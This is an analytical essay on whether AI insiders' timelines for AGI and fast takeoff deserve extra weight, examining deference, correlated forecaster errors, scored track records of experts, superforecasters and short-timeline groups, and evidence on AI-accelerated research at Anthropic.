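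Suppose ten people have independent impressions ranging from 2035 to 2055, with an average of 2045. All ten read a famous forecaster who says 2031, and each settles halfway between their own date and 2031. Their answers now range from 2033 to 2043, half the original spread, and average 2038. The forecaster didn't take part in the survey but has half the influence on its result. A reader who sees only the ten answers will probably take the narrower range as a sign that the experts are surer.

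Surveyors can ask for independent impressions directly. *Big Picture AI Safety* told participants to answer from their own model of the world and avoid deferring to others. That may help, though people can't always tell where their opinions came from. Asking participants for their estimates both with and without deference, and for the names of the people who influenced them, would show how much of a group's agreement comes from deference.

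People's views can also converge after they join a group. A newcomer who expects AGI in 2050 may hear colleagues argue for 2032 every day. Clarke worried about small groups whose members converge on a date only because they talk to each other most. Group members may also become more confident that AGI is near when a critic they dislike says it is far away.

An older survey of researchers working on long-term AI questions shows how much views can differ between organisations. Respondents estimated the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI systems that don't do what the people deploying them intended. The median was 70% among the five respondents from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and 26% among those from other named organisations. This difference could arise because people join organisations whose views they already share, or because they drift towards their colleagues'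 views after joining. A survey taken at one moment can't separate the two.

Copying probably matters most for volunteers and other campaigners, who have little first-hand information, and then for safety researchers, who form a small, close community. Executives copy less, but other people copy their estimates. In 2022 Christiano was already one of the people forum readers deferred to most, so many answers to later surveys may repeat his estimate of 1 in 3.

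### How many opinions are 59 opinions worth?

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is worth only as much as a smaller number of independent ones. In the simplest case, n people are equally reliable, and the errors of any two have the same correlation, ρ (rho). If one person's error has variance σ², the average of all n has variance

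σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

The average of k independent people would have variance σ²/k. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of judgements:

k = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

| Correlation between errors | 10 people | 59 people | 1,580 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 59 | 1,580 |
| 0.05 | 6.9 | 15 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.7 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

At a correlation of 0.5, the summit's 59 opinions are worth about two independent ones, and at 0.2 they are worth about five. At a correlation of ρ, no number of opinions can be worth more than 1/ρ independent ones. *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?* (1991) focuses on how much each additional correlated expert adds, which soon becomes almost nothing. At 0.5, the last 49 people at the summit add less than a fifth of one independent opinion to the first ten, so a surveyor would learn more from a few people outside the group.

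Finding ρ is the hard part, because it describes how people's errors are related, and nobody will know the errors until AGI arrives. Clemen, Fischer and Winkler (2000), in *Assessing dependence*, tested how well people judge correlations and found that experience with the subject helps somewhat, and that averaging one person's estimates from several methods can also help. It therefore makes sense to try a range of values for ρ.

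The summit's answers give a rough estimate of how much error the respondents shared. The median 25% date was 2030 and the median 50% date was 2033, or 4 and 7 years away. On the threshold model's log scale, these dates imply that a typical respondent's own uncertainty had a standard deviation of about 0.8, but the respondents' 50% dates had a standard deviation of only about 0.5. If respondents judged their own uncertainty correctly, their errors are typically larger than their disagreements, so much of the error must be shared. The shared part of the variance is 1 − (0.5/0.8)², or about 0.6, which is also the correlation between any two respondents' errors. By this estimate, the 59 answers together contain less information than two independent answers would.

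Respondents' errors can be correlated even if they didn't copy each other. *Combining Overlapping Information* deals with experts whose opinions are dependent because they share information, and everyone who forecasts AI sees many of the same test results. Forecasters are also unaware of many of the same things. If a war cuts off the supply of chips in 2028, the forecasts of people who have never met will all turn out to be too early. Copying adds to a correlation that would be fairly high anyway, and the same problem affects the 1,580 researchers.

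The effective number changes how precise the summit's date looks. If the errors were independent, the average timeline of 7 years would typically be off by about 10%, or less than a year. With a correlation of 0.6, the typical range would run from just under 4 years to 13, or from about 2030 to 2039. The date itself stays the same, but agreement among 59 people is much weaker evidence for it than it seems.

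### Asking the same people twice

A surveyor could separate most of these explanations by following people over time. The surveyor would ask for their timelines before they join an AI company or safety organisation, again a year later, and once more after they leave. The explanations predict different changes:

| Main cause of early dates | During the first year inside | After leaving |
|---|---|---|
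| Selection | Little change, because the date was early from the start | Little change |
| Private information | A change in either direction soon after gaining access | The advantage fades as results become public |
| Incentives | An earlier date as the person's stake grows | A later date once the person has sold any shares |
| The inside view | An earlier date for the person's own project | A later date for that project |
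| Copying | A move towards colleagues' dates, with less disagreement | A move towards the next group's dates |

Nobody seems to have published such a study, and the existing evidence is anecdotal. Buck knows employees who moderately changed their views on the risk of misaligned AI after learning how companies train their models, while others told him that the private information made little difference. The commentator Andrew Curran wrote that attitudes among people he knew at the labs began to shift in June 2026, according to IBTimes UK. He attributed the shift to more persistent models and growing abilities in internal tests. If he is right, private information changed their views, but colleagues who change their minds in the same month may also have influenced each other.

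## Checking each group's past forecasts

If insiders expect AGI early because they know more, they should also have forecast the AI progress of recent years better than outsiders did. Their AGI dates can't be checked yet, but many smaller forecasts can, most of them about test scores and company revenue.

### Scoring a group fairly

To compare two groups, a scorer needs both groups' answers to the same question, given at about the same time and with stated probabilities, and an outcome that anyone can check. An executive's remark that AI will soon replace programmers provides none of these.

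The usual measure of forecast accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose one forecaster gives an 80% chance that an AI will pass some exam this year, and another gives 30%. If the AI passes, the first scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and the second scores (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49. If it fails, they score 0.64 and 0.09. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25 on every question. A group's score is the average over many questions.

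Forecasters can't improve their expected score by exaggerating. Someone who believes the chance is q but reports p should expect a score of (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Only the first term depends on what they report, and it is zero when they report what they believe.

Scores on different sets of questions aren't comparable. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) gives a Brier score of 0.146 for the combined forecasts of superforecasters in general tournaments, compared with 0.195 for regular forecasters. *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020) gives the same 0.146 for Metaculus users' forecasts about AI in 2019. One set of questions may have been easier, so the matching scores don't show that Metaculus users are as good as superforecasters. Some scorers also use an older formula that doubles every score.

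### What forecasters expected in 2022

The best comparison of experts and superforecasters comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people answered 172 questions in 2022. By September 2025, the outcomes of 38 questions were known. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters and experts in the relevant field were about equally accurate overall, and far more accurate than educated members of the public.

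On AI, both groups expected too little. The table shows the probability each group gave to results that AI systems went on to achieve.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (school competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
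| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts were less wrong. On the Olympiad question, their Brier score of 0.84 was close to the other group's 0.95, but they had thought the result nearly four times as likely. When almost everyone considers an event improbable, the ratio between two groups' probabilities is more informative than the difference between their Brier scores.

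The experts were less accurate than the superforecasters on the same tournament's climate questions. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, against forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, so some of their advantage on AI may come from a general confidence in their own field that happened to be right about AI, rather than from greater knowledge.

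Individuals in both groups also failed to beat either of two simple rules, one that assumes no change and one that extends the current trend. The group medians may have beaten the no-change rule but not the trend rule. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the write-up of AI Impacts' first survey, had already noted that political experts do worse than crude extrapolation.

A forecaster's rank can also change quickly. In mid-2021 the machine learning professor Jacob Steinhardt ran a contest for superforecasters on the site Hypermind. They expected the best model to score about 13% on MATH by June 2022, and it scored 50%. Ajeya Cotra writes on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that Steinhardt had expected even slower progress than the superforecasters did. A year later he forecast MATH and MMLU scores for July 2023, and both results fell near the middle of his range. Over 2021 to 2023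 as a whole, Sarma and colleagues rank Steinhardt and the Metaculus crowd as the best calibrated and the Hypermind superforecasters as the furthest off.

AI researchers have a longer record, because AI Impacts has asked them to date the same milestones since 2016. In 2023, Alexander graded two rounds of these forecasts in *Through a Glass Darkly*. Of the 2016 forecasts he could settle, six were too early and six too late. Nine milestones from the 2022 round came sooner than researchers expected, and none came later. ChatGPT reached five of those nine about three months after the survey closed, though researchers had expected them to take four to ten years. Alexander suspects that researchers name whatever number of years sounds reasonable, regardless of when they are asked. In the six years between the two surveys, the typical predicted date moved later by three years.

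The count of nine to none exaggerates the contrast, though. The earliest date in the 2022 round was 2024, so no milestone could yet have been late in 2023. The errors were still large, because in eight of the nine cases researchers had given less than a 10% chance that the milestone would come so soon.

In 2019, the funder Open Philanthropy commissioned forecasts from Metaculus users, and by June 2023, 69 of the 111 questions had clear outcomes. Open Philanthropy (2023) found that users had expected too little progress on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems, and too much growth in computing power and the number of research papers. Across all the questions, their forecasts showed no bias in either direction. A mix of top Metaculus users and AI safety experts had answered an earlier set of questions, and their forecasts showed no bias either.

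### Eighteen months of fast progress

In October 2026, Benjamin Todd compared more groups over a more recent period in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Todd founded 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers, including in AI safety. He concluded that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most, that AI experts had underestimated it less, and that company leaders had mostly overestimated it slightly.

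Some of his evidence comes from LEAP, which he joined as a panellist in August 2025. He forecast then that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. Most panellists expected a lower score. The best score was 40% by the end of 2025. By September 2026 it was 94%, close to the level he had predicted for 2030.

Another LEAP question was about the time horizon, a measure from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR times skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, and finds the task length at which a model succeeds 50% or 80% of the time. In spring 2026, the experts' median forecast for the longest 80% horizon by the end of the year was 3.4 hours. The superforecasters expected 3.5 hours and the public 3, while Todd had forecast six. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that on 8 May, while the survey was still open,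 METR put a preview of Anthropic's Mythos at 3 hours 6 minutes.

The superforecasters did not predict slower progress than the experts on that question. They also expected an eight-hour horizon by 2028, two years earlier than the experts did. Moving the superforecasters' 2026 forecasts earlier to make up for their 2022 errors may therefore correct for a tendency they no longer have.

Revenue also grew faster than most people expected. Superforecasters predicted that OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue would be $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it had passed $100 billion by July. Todd's forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies may turn out too high.

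AI Impacts' researchers made the largest error on Todd's list. In December 2024 their median date for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. OpenAI announced a solution to one of those problems in September 2026, though nobody has formally validated it. Todd had given such a result only a 7% chance by the end of 2027. The same researchers put HLMI in 2042, so that date may also be too late.

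Todd's rule of thumb is that what company leaders said would happen in six months took six to eighteen. That is an error of only a year at most, but it means events took up to three times as long as predicted. If their longer forecasts are off by the same ratio, something they expect in three years could take up to nine.

Todd scores his own forecasts along with other people's, and he chose which ones to discuss. He reports that three of his formal forecasts fell within his stated ranges and that the two misses both predicted slower progress than occurred. In March 2025 he had argued that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, and critics accused him of believing company hype, so the conclusion that forecasts were too slow suits him. But he also reports evidence for the other side, that there has been no large effect on employment or economic growth so far, as he and most forecasters expected.

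The date of his review matters too. A forecast for the end of 2026 that is too low is proved wrong as soon as the actual figure passes it, but one that is too high can't be proved wrong until the year is over. A review in October will therefore show mostly underestimates, even if errors in both directions are equally common. The FrontierMath miss is far too big for the timing to matter, but the overall tally may look more balanced in January.

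### How people with short timelines have done

Nobody has scored the past forecasts of the summit's safety leaders as a group. The closest substitute is a survey of 421 people from around the start of 2025. The website AI Digest recruited them, mainly through its newsletter and posts on X, and most were early in their careers. Half expected HLMI by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that it would lead to something as bad as human extinction. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, compared their forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results.

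| | At the time of the survey | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems; a human expert scores 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

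Most of the benchmark forecasts were close. The respondents' forecasts were 20 points too low on Cybench, partly because some thought companies would avoid publicising their models' hacking skills. They also expected only about half the actual revenue. They judged their own uncertainty fairly well. Many added a range that they were 80% sure would contain the result, and across the seven questions with such ranges, about 77% of the ranges did.

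Some of the accuracy was luck. OpenAI announced its model o3 while the survey was open, and o3 scored about 25% on FrontierMath, where earlier models had scored 2%. Forecasts made before the announcement were about 30% too low, and those made afterwards were about 10% too high. These errors offset each other, so the combined median was almost exactly right.

The respondents did less well on questions about risk. They gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its own risk rating for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and 65% for models acting on their own. OpenAI raised all three. The median forecasts average a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time, though three questions are too few to conclude much from.

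Forecasts of FrontierMath scores allow a rough comparison with a broader panel. The AI Digest respondents expected a score of 40% by the end of 2025. Months later, most LEAP panellists expected less than 32% even by the end of 2026. The two surveys may have counted scores a little differently, but the AI Digest respondents, who had unusually short timelines, clearly did better here than a panel recruited for expertise and forecasting skill.

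Within the AI Digest group, however, respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 scored about the same on the benchmark questions as those who expected it later, and the small difference favoured those with longer timelines. One reason, according to Epoch AI, is that two people can agree on next year's test scores and disagree by decades about AGI, because only one of them thinks high scores mean that AGI is close.

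The best-known forecast from people with short timelines is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario, graded its own predictions in early 2026. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* reports that progress on the predicted quantities was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that pace, something the scenario put two years away would take about three. Scores on SWE-bench Verified, for instance, rose more slowly than predicted.

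The figure depends on the averaging method. Counting each prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* sets these aside because seven of the fifteen predictions concerned computing power. It also says that the grade may be too harsh on how much AI helps programmers. The AI Futures Project (2026) explains that the estimate of how much AI already helped in early 2025 was too high, which made later progress look smaller than it was. Todd cites a later update of 70–90%. The scenario underestimated revenue growth, putting the largest AI company's annualized revenue at $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

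METR's staff build the tests whose results other people forecast, and some of them have made forecasts too. Late in 2025, when the longest 50% time horizon METR had reported was 2 hours 42 minutes, a colleague informally polled about a dozen staff. On average, they gave a 68% chance that the longest reported horizon would pass 16 hours by the end of 2026, and a 29% chance that it would pass 32 hours. One reader objected that these forecasts were far above the trend.

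The poll's forecast now looks about right or too cautious. By February 2026 METR had put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and in May it put the Mythos preview at 16 hours or more. But METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours, the poll's threshold, are unreliable. The poll also applied only if METR was still reporting a similar measure at the end of the year, and respondents thought there was a good chance it wouldn't be. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported new METR results that include much longer and more open-ended tasks, so people could reasonably disagree about whether the measure is still the same.

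One METR forecaster underestimated AI progress despite a strong record. Cotra came third of the 421 people in the 2025 survey and later joined METR. In January 2026, her median forecast for the 50% horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours. A month later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), she called that much too low and guessed more than 100 hours.

Safety researchers may have underestimated AI's effect on research as well. According to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated in November that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, whereas the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Outsiders can't fully check METR's estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration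 at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

### Lists of failed predictions

Insiders have also made some famously bad forecasts. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, said people should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would outperform them within five years. The number of radiologists in the United States grew by 17% between 2014 and 2023.

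Hinton's radiologist forecast is one of eleven in AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026). Five had been settled by September 2026, and four of those, including Hinton's, had failed. In the other three failures, Dario Amodei predicted that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, Elon Musk predicted that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman predicted that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. The one success was Eliezer Yudkowsky's bet with Paul Christiano that an AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.

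One success in five is not a fair estimate of how often insiders are right, because the site logs the "loudest" predictions, and bold claims attract more attention than cautious ones. The site also has to turn loose statements into yes-or-no questions. For example, it grades Hinton on the number of radiologists, although part of what he said was about how well AI would read scans. Yudkowsky gets full credit for winning his bet, but people can sensibly bet on an event they think unlikely if the odds are good enough.

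The annual State of AI Report ends each edition with about ten predictions and grades all of them the following year. Of its 69 predictions from 2018 to 2025, 33 came true, 13 partly came true and 23 failed. Even this record is hard to judge because the predictions had no stated probabilities. Getting 48% fully right would be excellent if they were about unlikely events and poor if they were about nearly certain ones.

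Lists that make a group's forecasts look good can also mislead, because a prediction that is on track can still fail. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades a 2024 essay in which a former OpenAI researcher predicted AGI by 2027. It rates three of the essay's eight main predictions "on track", one clearly wrong, and the other four still open or too early to judge.

Forecasts of AGI itself are also hard to judge by their record, because until AGI arrives, every forecast whose deadline has passed must have failed. The list of failures will keep growing until AGI exists, whether that is in 2030 or 2130. These failures show that confident people have been wrong, which is a good reason to doubt anyone who is certain about a date, but not evidence that people who expect AGI soon today are wrong.

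### From test scores to AGI dates

Even if people close to the technology have forecast recent progress best, their AGI dates could be wrong, because the forecasts that can be checked so far are mostly about benchmarks and revenue.

High benchmark scores may not mean that AI can do the work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares horizons estimated from benchmarks with figures companies have published about their own research. At an 80% success rate, he puts the real horizon at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, while the benchmark-based estimates are 33 and 41 times as long. Part of the difference arises because METR times generally skilled people, and a specialist might finish the same task up to ten times faster. Even after a tenfold adjustment, the benchmark-based estimates would be three or four times as long as the real horizons.

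Progress on real work has still been fast. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that from March to October its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. AI does worst on tasks where answers can't be checked automatically. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). If AGI depends mainly on the judgement such work requires, a good record on benchmarks is little help in predicting when it will arrive.

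Even the time horizon measures progress unevenly. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Someone who correctly extrapolated the trend over the easier range may not do as well over the harder one.

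The recent successes also aren't independent, so they count as closer to one correct forecast than ten. Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would continue. It did, which raised scores in mathematics, coding and hacking, and probably revenue too. If the errors on ten such questions have a correlation of 0.7, the formula for the effective number of judgements gives the equivalent of about 1.4 independent questions.

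One correct forecast doesn't show whether a forecaster is knowledgeable or just always says "soon". After a period of fast progress, a forecaster who always predicts fast progress is certain to look right, while one who studies the evidence and is right three times out of four has only a 75% chance of doing so. The result therefore slightly favours the one who knows nothing, and only a slow period would distinguish them. The closest examples of a slow period so far are the forecasts of computing power and paper counts before 2023 and the slow progress on SWE-bench in 2025, and in both cases the forecasters expected too much.

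In the 2022 tournament, the correlations between participants' accuracy on short-term questions and their estimates of various long-term risks were all close to zero. This finding is about risks rather than dates, but it agrees with the AI Digest result, where people with early and late HLMI dates had similar scores.

Experts and superforecasters also estimated the chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by 2030 that AGI exists. Experts put it at 9% and superforecasters at 1%. A yes would favour the experts by nine to one, but a no would favour the superforecasters by only about 1.1 to one, because both groups thought a no very likely.

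For forecasts of test scores or revenue a year or two ahead, the record is a good reason to trust people who follow AI closely over general forecasters who don't, and to allow company leaders up to three times as long as they say. It is a much weaker reason to do the same for AGI dates. It might help in choosing between two dates that seem equally credible, but it can't justify replacing the researchers' 2042 with the safety leaders' 2033.

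The safety leaders could easily build a record of their own. Sarma and colleagues recommend frequent tournaments on questions that resolve within six to 24 months, with scores for each type of forecaster. The summit's organisers could add ten such questions to their next survey, put the same ones to LEAP in the same month, and publish both groups' scores a year later. They should include some questions on topics where AI has fallen short of expectations before, so that habitually answering "soon" could lower a forecaster's score.

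## Weighing insider views on takeoff

Past forecasts of test scores and revenue help a little in judging AGI dates. They hardly help with takeoff, because AI does not yet do most of the research that improves it, and forecasts of what happens once it does cannot yet be checked.

Selection is probably stronger for views on takeoff too. Someone who expects AI to improve slowly after AGI can hope that companies and governments will have years to correct their mistakes, and so has less reason to change careers. Suppose 30% of informed people expect a fast takeoff, and they are four times as likely as the other 70% to join a safety organisation. They would then make up 63% of its staff, so most respondents in a staff poll would expect a fast takeoff even though most informed people do not.

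But insiders also have more private evidence about takeoff than about almost anything else. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) points out that much of the data on whether AI is speeding up AI research exists only inside the companies. Its 22 authors include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic, and the academics Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

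### Whether each doubling comes faster than the last

By an intelligence explosion, Chan and colleagues mean a burst of AI-driven progress that squeezes years of advances into months or less. It could happen because better AI does more research, which improves AI further. They estimate that OpenAI's computing power could already run the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million researchers, if AI reached expert level at today's running costs. Working against this, the easy discoveries run out, so each improvement takes more research than the last. For a world in which AI does all AI research, both effects fit into one line:

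growth rate of A = c × A^(a − b)

A is the quality of AI software, a measures how much progress speeds up with extra research labour, b measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find, and c is a constant. The ratio a/b is the "returns to research effort". Each doubling of A takes less time than the one before if this ratio is above 1, but longer if it is below 1, in which case progress fades.

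Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated a and b in 2025 from the history of three areas of AI research. Their averages were 1.40 and 1.01, which puts the returns at about 1.4. Each doubling then takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months, and by then AI is improving more than ten times as fast as today.

If the returns were 0.8 instead, with b unchanged, each doubling would take 15% longer than the last, and the same nine doublings would take more than six years. The data can't rule this out. The central estimates for the three areas run from 1.2 to 1.9, but two of the 90% ranges extend below 1, one as far as 0.38.

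The estimates could also overstate the returns, because computing power grew quickly over the same period and some gains credited to software may have depended on hardware. But most estimates ignore improvements made after a model's main training, which would make the returns look too low.

The equation also leaves out the computing power that researchers need to test ideas. If useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that software alone can't produce an intelligence explosion. But small experiments may be enough to predict what works at large scale. The companies have records of their own experiments, and publishing that data could do more to answer this question than letting their staff take part in another survey.

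### What broader samples expect

In 2023, AI Impacts gave each participant one of three questions about an intelligence explosion. One presented the argument that if AI does nearly all research and development, the feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. Grace and colleagues report that most respondents to this question gave the argument at least an "about even chance" of being broadly correct.

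That majority includes people who were undecided, and the argument claims only that the feedback could have this effect, so a researcher might accept it and still think an explosion is unlikely. The result does show that people outside the safety organisations and leading companies take the idea seriously, but it is a poor estimate of how many expect a fast takeoff.

In a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute, METR (2025) asked for something easier to check. The study used "effective compute", which combines computing power with better methods. If a new model uses twice the computing power, and its methods need only half as much for the same performance, effective compute has risen fourfold. Participants estimated the chance that, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow as much as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024, which would make progress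 three times as fast.

The median was 20% among eight experts and 8% among ten superforecasters. The organisers invited the experts for their experience in technical research or in forecasting AI. Five had a relevant higher degree or had done machine learning research, and all eight had some practice in forecasting AI trends. METR concedes that these eight don't represent AI experts in general. People may well take up AI forecasting because they expect AI to change a lot.

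Once both groups assumed that AI could outdo human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, their estimates were much closer, at 20.5% for the experts and 18% for the superforecasters. This suggests they had disagreed mostly about whether AI would become that capable, which tests can show, and less about what would follow.

Oddly, the experts' answer barely moved. Perhaps they already thought such AI was almost certain to arrive in time, or perhaps the medians of such small groups are too rough to compare this way. When participants instead assumed that a panel of experts agreed AI could replace human researchers, the expert participants thought threefold acceleration more likely than not, while some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

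The groups disagreed far more about the effects on society. The superforecasters gave each of four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year, a median probability below 0.5%, while the experts gave each a median above 18%. Assuming threefold or even tenfold acceleration did not close the gap. A reader who accepts the experts' odds of a fast takeoff therefore has to judge their views of its consequences separately.

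### Researchers at companies and at universities

In August and September 2025, Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers about their opinions and the reasons for them. These were the 25 who agreed out of 182 invited. The team found seven by searching the academic literature for phrases such as "intelligence explosion", eight through conference workshops on related subjects, and ten through recommendations from earlier participants or contacts in MATS, a training programme for AI safety research.

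Given those recruitment routes, it isn't surprising that 20 of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. That total is weak evidence of what researchers in general think. The comparison between groups is more useful, although it includes only seven current company researchers, four former ones and nine academics.

Most of the current company researchers saw a fairly clear path to automated AI research through steady improvement, while academics more often expected obstacles that would take new ideas to overcome. Exceptions included one professor who saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student, and one company researcher who expected automation to be gradual and objected to treating it as all or nothing.

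The participants offered several explanations for the divide. A former company researcher said people inside had watched the objections of two and four years earlier turn out to be false. Others said "deep believers" tend to leave universities for the companies, which is a selection effect. Sceptics pointed to the companies' incentive to overpromise to investors.

Academics face pressures too. One PhD student said anyone in academia who raises an intelligence explosion risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", and a company researcher thought academics feared losing their funding. Company leaders, by contrast, encourage their staff to discuss the idea. Academics' doubts are therefore not a neutral baseline for measuring the bias of company staff. Participants also said their colleagues tended to think as they did, so these 25 interviews probably contain far fewer than 25 independent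 judgements.

### What Anthropic has measured

In September 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the figure uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, where AI works without a human in the loop. "Leads" means AL4, where Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt under human supervision. More than 90% of the work involved AI at least as a collaborator, and none of it reached AL5.

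Anthropic derived the ratings from internal records, including Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges that no standard method exists and that using AI to evaluate work done by AI is risky. If an AI rater overstates AI's role, 26% is too high. The rise since February would still be real, unless the overstatement also grew over those six months.

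We could infer little about speed from the 26% figure even if it were accurate. If it referred to working time, and Claude did its part instantly while everything else took as long as before, the work would take 74% of the original time, which is only a 1.35-fold speedup. If Claude did 90% instantly, the speedup would be tenfold. The speedup therefore depends mostly on how much of the work AI can't yet do. A company may also take on more of the tasks that AI has made easier, which raises AI's share of the work without adding much progress.

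Figures about code have the same weakness. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, divides building a leading model into engineering and research. On the engineering side, the company's staff shipped eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that went into production. The Decoder notes that the real productivity gain is unclear. Some of the extra code may not have been worth writing by hand.

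Anthropic is more cautious about the overall effect, judging in its August 2026 risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). This estimate is more useful for assessing takeoff than either 26% or 80%, but it is a judgement, and a modest answer may also spare the company awkward questions about safety.

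People who study these gains disagree about how much higher productivity speeds up progress. Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would take a productivity gain about ten times the one it had observed. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by a researcher at the safety nonprofit Redwood Research, argues that progress would much more than double if staff worked about forty times as fast. The researcher guesses that working five times as fast would be enough to double it, and that a model from the AI Futures Project implies about eight. Anyone who hears that AI has made a company's staff "four times as productive" has to choose among these estimates before drawing a conclusion about takeoff.

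### METR's look inside the company

NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR relied on interviews with Anthropic staff and on internal data, which the company provided between mid-August and late October, for its November estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. METR takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it access to their models. In a statement published in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the company's redactions, saying the redacted details would help others go faster.

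The estimate has wide margins. According to Globaia, METR would not have been surprised by a speedup of 1.3 or 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speedup. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, by Chan and Huamani, includes two more of METR's caveats. The speedup may apply only to well-specified tasks that a computer can grade, and Anthropic may have understated its earlier progress. METR did confidently rule out faster growth in training compute as the cause.

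METR and Anthropic's August report used different baselines, so their results don't necessarily conflict. METR compared Anthropic's recent pace with its pace from March 2024 to October 2025, while Anthropic compared its pace with what it would have been without AI. If the pace doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI made progress about 1.8 times as fast, which is still just under two. Any help AI was already giving before October 2025 would add to that.

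A doubled pace would also fall short of the threefold acceleration in the question from METR's 2025 study. Two years at double the usual pace would produce four years of ordinary progress, and the question requires six. The comparison is rough because the baselines differ, but progress would have to speed up further soon for the answer to be yes by 2029.

### Faster research and self-sustaining research

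AI can double the speed of research without causing an intelligence explosion. The speedup may be a one-time gain, after which progress continues at the new speed. Acceleration sustains itself only if each improvement in AI speeds up research enough to bring the next one sooner.

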